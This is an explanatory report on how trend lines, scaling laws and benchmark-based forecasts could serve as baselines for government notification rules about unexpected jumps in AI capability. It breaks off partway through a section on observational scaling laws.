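# Trend lines as a baseline for judging whether an AI capability gain is unexpected

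## What makes a gain in AI capability unexpected?

Governments that want early warning of dangerous developments in artificial intelligence (AI) could agree to notify one another, or require AI developers to notify them, when AI systems make an unexpected jump in ability. Such a rule needs a notification trigger, which is a condition that obliges a state or developer to inform others. The condition is fairly easy to write for an accident or a theft, because someone can date and describe the event. A jump in ability is unexpected only compared with what people expected beforehand, so the rule has to specify that expectation in writing. One way to do so is with a trend baseline, the capability level expected at a given date or amount of computing, based on a curve fitted to earlier models.

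Current practice mostly does not use a fixed expectation of AI capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting, which formally notifies a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred, from information sharing. A developer's briefing on a novel capability counts as information sharing, so the developer and the agency decide together what is useful to pass on. Making these briefings mandatory would require specifying which capabilities are novel enough to report.

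A record score is too weak a test of whether a gain is unexpected, because records are routine. Since February 2024, the lead on one combined index of AI ability has changed hands 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Expert opinion changes too quickly to be a reliable baseline, so a rule based on it would have to specify both the expert and the date. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative to her.

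A developer's internal forecast has a worse defect because outsiders cannot see it and the developer can revise it after the fact. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on limits for AI, raises the same worry about companies' safety thresholds, arguing that without clear and measurable definitions, a company can easily reinterpret a rule so that its next model passes.

A fitted line avoids much of this. METR publishes the raw data and analysis code behind its trend. Anyone who applies the same fitting rule to the same data gets the same expected level, whatever result they were hoping for. Anyone can also run a backtest by fitting the curve to early data only and comparing its predictions with later results. By contrast, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let evaluators see inside its research operation but redacted most of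 the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other governments could not have reconstructed METR's judgement from the published text.

Comparing a model with a trend line is mechanical only after someone has chosen the data, the curve and the way of correcting mistakes. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). A rule would have to settle these choices before the arrival of a model that someone wants to classify one way or the other. The people who fit these curves don't treat them as laws either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a trend in AI hacking ability to help governments prepare. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the curve an imperfect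 model and says it is not a prediction.

### What the lines measure

A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, matter most for a notification rule. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, estimate that the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶ operations and that this figure grows about fivefold a year.

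During the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average error of those predictions, and training reduces it. Few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself rather than downstream capability, which is performance on a task that matters to someone, such as repairing a program or finding a security flaw. Bengio and colleagues caution that real-world performance may not improve smoothly with training compute even where technical measures do.

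Reasoning models have made trend lines harder to interpret. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to train these models to work through long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The term covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, so a break in a trend at that time is hard to attribute to a single cause.

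A test is saturated when the best models score too near the maximum to be told apart. The effective maximum can be below 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined CyberGym, a test that asks models to crash software through known flaws, and found that about 5% of the flaws had descriptions too vague to act on. It therefore set the ceiling at 95%, and suspected that even this was too high. On a saturated test, a large gain in capability can look small. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

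### From a gap to a number of months

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task an AI is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and it serves as a measure of difficulty. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a human expert would.

Horizons have grown too much to show clearly on a linear scale. GPT-2, from 2019, could manage tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5, from August 2025, could manage tasks of around three hours. Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the difference at 5,400-fold. On a linear chart ten centimetres tall, GPT-2 would sit about a fiftieth of a millimetre above zero, and nearly every other early model would also be close to zero. A logarithmic scale gives each doubling the same height, so the step from two seconds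 to four takes up as much room as the step from two hours to four. Growth by a constant factor per year then appears as a straight line.

The slope of that line is usually expressed as a doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. In the GPT figures, a factor of 5,400 is about 12.4 doublings, and the two models are roughly 78 months apart, so each doubling took a little over six months on average.

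With a doubling time in hand, a gap above the line becomes a length of time. Months ahead of trend means how much later the baseline would have reached the level that a model has now:

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(measured level ÷ predicted level)

If the doubling time is four months, a new model at twice the predicted level is four months ahead of the trend, because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. At four times the predicted level it is eight months ahead, and at one and a half times it is a little over two months ahead.

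Some measures rise in a roughly straight line without a logarithm. For these, dividing the gap between a score and the trend line by the yearly gain gives the lead in years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a model 3.5 points above the line is three months ahead. Converting gaps to time is useful because points on an index and hours of work cannot otherwise be compared.

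A model's lead in months also depends on the slope of the trend line, though. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months; by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. A model at twice the predicted level would be eight months ahead by the older estimate and less than five by the newer one. Scores are also uncertain. The ECI score of GPT-5.5 Pro, a model from April 2026, has a 90% interval from 158.95 to 164.88, a width equal to about five months of progress at the current slope. A figure for months ahead should therefore come with a range, as in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which puts one model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

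### One new model against a fitted line

Models scatter around any trend, so about half will land above it even when nothing unusual has happened. Judging whether a model is far enough above the trend to be unexpected requires the right kind of error band, and people often confuse two kinds.

A confidence interval is the range of uncertainty around an estimated quantity, such as a line's slope, its height at a given date or a single model's score. A prediction interval is the range in which the next single observation should fall. Penn State's statistics notes, *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, distinguish estimating the average response at a given value of x from predicting one new response at that value.

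Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* uses the example of a line relating skin cancer deaths to latitude. At 40 degrees north, the average is about 150 deaths per 10 million people, and the 95% prediction interval for an individual location runs from about 111 to 189. More data would give a more precise estimate of the average, but individual locations would still vary for reasons other than latitude. The prediction interval has to cover both the uncertainty about the average and this variation, which is why LibreTexts' *Confidence interval for the mean and prediction intervals for a new observation* describes it as much wider than the confidence interval for the average.

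The same reasoning applies to models plotted by release date as to locations plotted by latitude. A new model is a single case, so only the prediction interval can show whether it is surprising. A trigger set at the edge of the confidence interval around the line would get worse as evidence accumulated, because each additional model would narrow the interval and more and more ordinary models would fall outside it.

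The slope of METR's time horizon trend is less sensitive to errors in human completion times than the horizons of individual models are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for these errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while counting failed human attempts by itself raised individual models' horizons by 28–47%.

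Textbook prediction intervals also rest on assumptions that fit AI trends poorly. They hold within the range of the data, and they depend heavily on the scatter being normally distributed. A notification trigger always concerns a date after the last model on the chart, so a standard interval is probably too narrow, by an amount that depends on how it is built.

### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes one model scores far above the trend line, and the trend then continues as before. GPT-4 is the clearest past case. It scored 126.2 on the ECI at its release in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, as other developers caught up. These early scores are rough (GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130), but a year at the top is hard to explain as noise.

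When the trend line gets steeper, the surprise repeats with each release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to four measures of capability, predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and the second line two to three times as steep. The trend may have steepened again more recently. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

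When a model is released, an outlier looks the same as the first point on a steeper trend line. After two models beat its trend in spring 2026, AISI said it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of faster progress. Later models will show which it was, but if the trend has steepened, the old baseline becomes less accurate in the meantime. Suppose a line that rose by 6 points a year starts to rise by 14. One year later, a model exactly on the new line is 8 points above the old one, or 16 months ahead of it, and the gap keeps growing. A trigger still tied to the old line would then fire for every frontier release, including those that everyone expected.

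The remaining kind of surprise is a new ability on a task that had no trend line, because every earlier model scored near zero. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, at which language models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, instead of gradually as the models grew. Researchers call such jumps emergent capabilities and disagree about how unpredictable they are. A rule that checks models at release could miss the gain in addition, because it came from a change in how people used the models. No baseline covers this kind of surprise directly. A trigger for it would need a list of tasks that no model can yet do, and somebody to keep testing models on them.

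An expected gain can also be dangerous. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that practical impact can jump hugely even when the lines on graphs stay straight. A model can match the trend exactly and still be the first that can do serious harm. He thinks society's response should depend on the model's absolute ability and on the trend, and much less on its lead over other models. This is a good argument for pairing a trend-based trigger with fixed capability thresholds. The trigger is still worth having because it is meant to flag cases where preparations timed to the trend will be late.

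### Four candidate baselines

The oldest approach relates training compute to loss. It uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that links compute, data or model size to loss or performance. A developer knows its compute before training begins, so it could in principle use a scaling law to predict a model's results before the model exists.

An observational scaling law is a scaling relation that researchers estimate from many developers' existing models, without training new ones. It predicts downstream capability directly, and outsiders can fit it using published scores.

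Trend lines for combined benchmark scores such as the ECI plot capability against release date instead of compute. Pooling many tests lets the trend continue when one of them saturates, but the combined score's unit has no plain meaning.

Time horizons are also plotted against date, but they are expressed in hours of human work, which are easy to understand. Measuring them requires enough long tasks and human experts to establish how long each one takes.

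The choice of measure can decide whether a gain counts as unexpected. In Epoch AI's comparison of four measures, the same generation of models was ahead of the old trend on three and on trend on the fourth. The three that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth was built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, however, so it may have missed an acceleration.

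## How far can compute or loss predict what a new model can do?

Predicting a new model's ability from its compute budget means first predicting its loss from compute, then its task performance from loss. The first step has worked well within a single developer's training recipe. The second works for averages over many tasks but often fails for individual tasks. Developers have also found ways to raise ability that neither step accounts for.

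### From compute to loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They found that when a developer picks the best model size for its budget and has plenty of text, loss follows a power law in compute:

loss = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The constant depends on how the developer splits text into pieces, so Kaplan and colleagues attach no deeper meaning to it. The exponent matters more because it sets how fast loss falls as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

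Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into a straight line with a slope of −0.05, so researchers plot these results with logarithmic scales on both axes. The line held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed later work and found that nearly every study fitting this simple form reports about the same exponent.

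The line cannot go on forever, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly and some loss will always remain. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that limit into their formula, which they fitted to more than 400 models:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. The second term is the penalty for a model's limited size, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of text.

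Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, Chinchilla's size penalty is about 0.081 and its data penalty about 0.075, so its predicted loss is 1.974. Gopher, an older model, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is smaller, at 0.050, but its data penalty is much larger, at 0.132, so its predicted loss is 2.000.

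Chinchilla and Gopher used about the same compute, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, including by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. An outsider who knew only the compute would have predicted the same result for both.

The two formulas also predict different gains from more compute. Scaling Chinchilla up tenfold, with the increase shared equally between model size and training text, lowers the predicted loss from 1.974 to 1.921, a drop of less than 3%. The simple power law predicts an 11% drop for the same increase because it puts no floor on the loss. Yet each formula fitted its own data well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, recommends treating such a law as a local empirical model for this reason. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually fit these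 laws while holding the model design and training data constant, and that both the form and the constants may change when the setup does.

The error bars around a published law can be wrong too. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, but the original study probably had fewer than 500. The fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers later confirmed, and the correct interval is about 50 times wider. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from the colours of points on a published chart to find the error. Until then, a trigger based on the original fit would have flagged ordinary models as surprises.

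### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

A developer with its own small runs can make much better predictions than an outsider with a published formula. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4, each using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used this fit to predict the model's final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. The prediction used no partial results from the GPT-4 run and was highly accurate.

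The same report gives no figures for GPT-4's size, training compute or data, so nobody outside the company could have made the forecast or used it to judge whether GPT-4 was a surprise.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It based the forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

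The method leaves out tasks that matter for a notification rule. A pass rate very close to zero is hard to measure, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the series could solve at least once, given enough attempts. This excludes tasks that a small model cannot do at all but a large one might. The report also describes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had scored worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the decline, so a line through the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

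### From loss to tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues published a test of the second step in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public datasets of web text and other sources. They first fitted a law relating compute to loss, which predicted the loss of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%, using experiments that took 300 times less compute.

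They then related loss to the share of questions a model gets wrong:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

The constants ε, k and γ are estimated from the data. As loss falls, the second term grows and the error rate drops. Together, the two formulas predict an error rate from a compute budget.

The table shows how far the chained prediction missed for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, as a percentage of the true error rate. If a model got 30% of questions wrong, a relative error of 80% would mean the forecast was 6% or 54%.

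| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA (science facts) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

Averages do better mainly because errors cancel. Each test's peculiarities, such as the wording of its questions or the number of answer choices, push some results above the curve and others below it. If the 17 errors were independent and about equal in size, averaging would divide them by the square root of 17, or about four. The single-task errors in the C4 column average 35%, so cancellation alone would leave an error of about 9%. The actual errors on the averages are far smaller, and some of this is probably luck.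 Gadre and colleagues fitted the second formula to six models, and when they left out the largest, the RedPajama error on the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

They also chose the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model beat guessing by at least ten points. That is a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, but it leaves out tasks that small models cannot do, much as the HumanEval forecast did.

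A forecast can be accurate for the average across tests and still be far off on one of them. If the error rate on one of 17 tests fell by 34 points more than predicted, that would lower the average by only two points. Someone worried about hacking or biology would want to know the result on that one test.

The type of text used to measure loss also matters. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss on other kinds of text improves roughly in parallel with loss on the training text. But Gadre and colleagues found that models trained on C4, a dataset filtered for English, often had losses on code far from the predicted values, although predictions for German held up.

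### Why single scores resist prediction

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty of predicting capabilities to how multiple-choice tests convert probabilities into scores. They ran five families of open models on twelve such tests and tracked each question through the scoring process.

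A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, which is close to what loss measures, rises steadily with compute. On the ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The scoring software then discards every continuation except the listed answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, after which only about 40% of questions had a correlation that strong. Finally, it marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest probability, which weakened the correlation further. The correlation weakened in the same order in more than 80% of the combinations of test, model family and statistic checked.

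The cause is the probability the model puts on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-way question a probability of 0.4. It scores a point if the other 0.6 is spread evenly, because each wrong answer then has 0.2, but it scores nothing if the 0.6 is all on one wrong answer. The loss on the right answer is the same either way. Predicting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probability on every wrong answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues found could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability on the right answer.

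Adding questions to a test does not remove this distortion. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason to expect gains and losses to balance across questions. Averaging across tests can still succeed, as it did for Gadre and colleagues, because different tests have different distortions, which can offset one another.

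Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong answer to each question, but they leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately. Their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. Many tests that now matter for safety require a model to complete a long task. These tests have no listed wrong answers, and performance on them is hard to predict for other reasons.

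### How often the relation holds

The good averages came from 17 tasks selected from the 46 that Gadre and colleagues had tested. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to all 46 and checked how many show a regular relationship between loss and performance.

Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular if its scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, for example e raised to the power of the loss. This standard is generous, because it accepts any curve that a simple transformation can straighten. They plotted each task and sorted the plots into six types by shape, without giving a numerical cut-off. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, were regular. On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss improved. On others, scores changed direction, scattered widely or showed no trend. On the rest, scores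 followed an S-shaped curve, which they call breakthrough scaling and which is hard to extrapolate from its flat early part.

They sorted tasks by shape, so another team might have counted a few more or fewer. The models were small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a task can look trendless because every model is guessing. So 39% doesn't estimate the share for frontier models. It does show that a rule could not assume a regular relation for an unchecked task.

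They then measured the same models' loss on different text. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models did better for a given loss on C4 but worse for a given loss on the code.

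The last comparison used a second set of models, from a 2025 project by Magnusson and colleagues. Lourie and colleagues took 200 saved versions of these models, which had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4 to plot them on the same chart as the first set. The two projects had ten tasks in common, but the analysis excluded one of them, SIQA, because the first project's software had wrong answer keys for it.

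Three tasks produced different trends in the two sets. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. Commonsense QA had a clean trend in the second project, but its trend changed direction in the first, which used a version with fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Two competent teams would produce differences like these without noticing. A regulator comparing a new model with a published curve would have to match the number of answer choices, the question format and the text used to measure loss before treating a gap as meaningful.

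### Abilities that appear suddenly

The S-shaped curves are part of the dispute over emergent capabilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain scale perform at about chance and larger ones do much better. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models.

Their argument is easiest to see with a task that requires every token of a long answer to be correct. If the answer is 50 tokens long, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time produces a perfect answer about 0.5% of the time. At 95% per token the figure is 8%, and at 99% it is about 60%. Per-token accuracy has improved smoothly, and the loss would show this, but a chart of perfect answers looks flat and then rises sharply. Giving partial credit would make the improvement look gradual again.

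This explains some jumps but not others. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that using the smoother Brier score did not restore the link between compute and performance on multiple-choice tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tasks on which performance starts to improve only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold.

Neither explanation lets a forecaster predict the scale at which a model will first solve a given task, so the dispute matters less for a notification rule than it might seem. A threshold in loss is visible only after some model has crossed it. The smooth explanation helps only a forecaster who already has a partial-credit score for the task and results from smaller models. For many dangerous tasks, only the finished result counts. An attack that gets 45 of 50 steps right may do no harm, so the practical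 jump is real even when the partial-credit score rises smoothly.

### Gains that pretraining compute misses

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress elsewhere.

Better methods can improve a model without more compute, as in the change from Gopher to Chinchilla. There are similar gains in later stages of training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that doing the arithmetic in a model's final layer at higher precision raised the upper limit on its pass rate under reinforcement learning from 0.52 to 0.61. This gain could not have been predicted from compute. It also depended on the rest of the setup, since the same change made little difference to a model of the same size trained with their best recipe.

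Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured the combined effect of such improvements. For each of six tests, they used results from thousands of open models to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute stay below after all later training. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four tests, mostly of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of newer models under the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%. On a test of hard competition mathematics, the boundary for a given amount of compute kept rising.

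Even with the good result, a boundary that lets through 4% of models instead of the intended 2% would make a trigger set there fire twice as often as planned. And the drift was on mathematics, one of the subjects where reinforcement learning works best. Zhang and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining are already near the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Pretraining compute is therefore most useful for predicting abilities that later training changes little.

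Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for relatively little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for this stage, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Under the simple power law, 3.75% more compute would lower loss by about 0.2%, but this stage rewards correct solutions rather than lower loss on text. The compute used for it has since grown quickly, increasing more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. This probably accounts for much of the separate, steeper trend of reasoning models on benchmark charts.

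### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning had a dependable scaling law of its own, a rule could simply ask for a second compute figure. Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt at one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their formula describes the pass rate R on a set of problems after compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before this training, and A is the ceiling it approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. B was about 2 for their best recipe, so a model has made 80% of its gain at twice M and 94% at four times M. They chose an S-shaped curve because a pass rate cannot exceed 1 and because power laws gave less stable fits.

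The curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000 similarly well. Three independent runs of the same recipe gave an uncertainty of ±0.02 in the ceiling, which is small compared with the 0.09 difference that the precision change made.

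The prediction was tested under narrow conditions. It extended only two or three times beyond the fitted range, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast extended 10,000 times. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Each recipe had its own performance ceiling, and a recipe that looked better at a small budget could end up worse at a large one. The curve therefore predicts how a particular run will progress and cannot be applied to another developer's run.

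Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such a law predicts performance on other kinds of tasks. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics problems alone and once with some coding problems added. They fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, using the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took the compute to almost twice the fitted amount.

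Within the fitted range, both curves matched the data almost perfectly, with an average R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.99. Beyond that range, predictions stayed reliable for mathematics and for the average of all tests but became erratic for coding and planning. The two curves also diverged, with scores from the run on mathematics alone staying closer to the straight line. Scores from the mixed run levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overstated them. A forecaster could not have known from the fitted data which curve to use.

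Even the direction of change was hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from Google's Gemma family on the same mathematics problems, and on many tests outside mathematics its scores moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. If a developer disclosed the compute and the training problems, an outsider still would not know whether an untested ability had risen or fallen.

The prospects for prediction look no better outside language models. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against the existence of reinforcement learning scaling laws that hold in arbitrary environments. It also points out that earlier studies of such laws mostly did not check their predictions.

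### Compute spent on the answer

A model's ability also depends on how much compute its user uses after training, for instance by letting it try a problem many times. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A problem with a 0.2% chance per attempt looks unsolved in an ordinary test, but the model has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

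Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of extra attempts on a planning task called BoxNet. Before reinforcement learning, their Qwen model solved 3.8% of problems on the first attempt and 34.0% within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 9.9% and 51.0%. Extra attempts therefore raised the success rate more than the extra training did, without changing the model's training compute or loss. Extra attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a correct answer among the failures, which is easy when the task is to crash a program or write a proof that a computer can check.

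Scores for one attempt and for many can also move in opposite directions. In the same experiments, the most common pattern, especially in mathematics, was that a model did better on the first attempt after reinforcement learning but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts. Whether this counts as a gain or a loss depends on the number of attempts used for the baseline, so a rule for judging whether a result is unexpected would have to specify that number and the budget for each attempt.

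### What an outsider can do with a disclosed figure

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model used five times the training compute of the last one, about a year's growth at the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate. If the earlier model resembled Chinchilla, the new model's loss would be about 2% lower under the corrected formula and nearly 8% lower under the simple power law. To predict a test score from that loss, the regulator would need results from smaller models trained on the same data in the same way. Even then, it could trust only a prediction of the average score over many familiar tests. With errors of up to 82%, as Gadre and colleagues found, almost any result on a single skill, such as finding security flaws, would fall within the expected range.

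The regulator would also need to know what the figure covers. A total that combines pretraining with reinforcement learning doesn't show the split between them, and the two follow different curves.

A disclosed loss value is more informative than a compute figure because it also reflects the quality of the training recipe. Loss values are comparable between developers only if they all measure loss on the same text and in the same units. A regulator could name a public text for this, but developers might train on it. Loss would still not reflect the capability gained from reinforcement learning or from giving the model extra attempts at a task.

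The developer is in a much better position to make predictions, because it has results from its smaller training runs. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If a developer filed its forecast with a regulator before training, it could not rewrite the forecast afterwards, which removes one of the main objections to using developers' own expectations. A developer that wanted to avoid notifying anyone of an unexpected gain could still file a forecast that was too high, so the regulator would need a baseline from outside the company to compare it with.

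## Do existing models predict the next one better than compute does?

Knowing a new model's compute doesn't tell an outsider how well its developer used it. Benchmark scores reflect how well it was used, because a better training recipe produces higher scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore used scores instead of compute. They used about 100 public models, trained none of their own, and predicted a model's performance on a hard task from its scores on several easier ones.

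### How the method works

The main dataset had 77 base models (models that have only been pretrained) from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had scores on eight common tests of general knowledge, school science, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language understanding.

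A model that does well on one of the eight tests usually does well on the others, so the table of 77 models' scores contains a lot of repetition. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, removes this repetition by finding the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first of these components accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second leans towards mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming. Three numbers, together called S, can therefore replace a model's eight scores.

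Two formulas connect S to compute and to the hard task:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

logit(Y) = β · S + α

C is training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability. Y is the score on the hard task, as a share between 0 and 1, and logit(Y) is the logarithm of Y ÷ (1 − Y), which straightens an S-shaped curve. The constants β and α depend on the task and are the same for every family. The second formula does not include compute, so a forecaster can apply it to models whose developers disclose nothing about training.

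Ruan and colleagues checked the first formula on model families with published compute figures. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

### Two families with similar compute

GSM8K is a test of school mathematics problems. Ruan and colleagues published a fitted formula for scores on it when the prompt includes worked solutions as examples, leaving GSM8K itself out of the inputs:

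logit(Y) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

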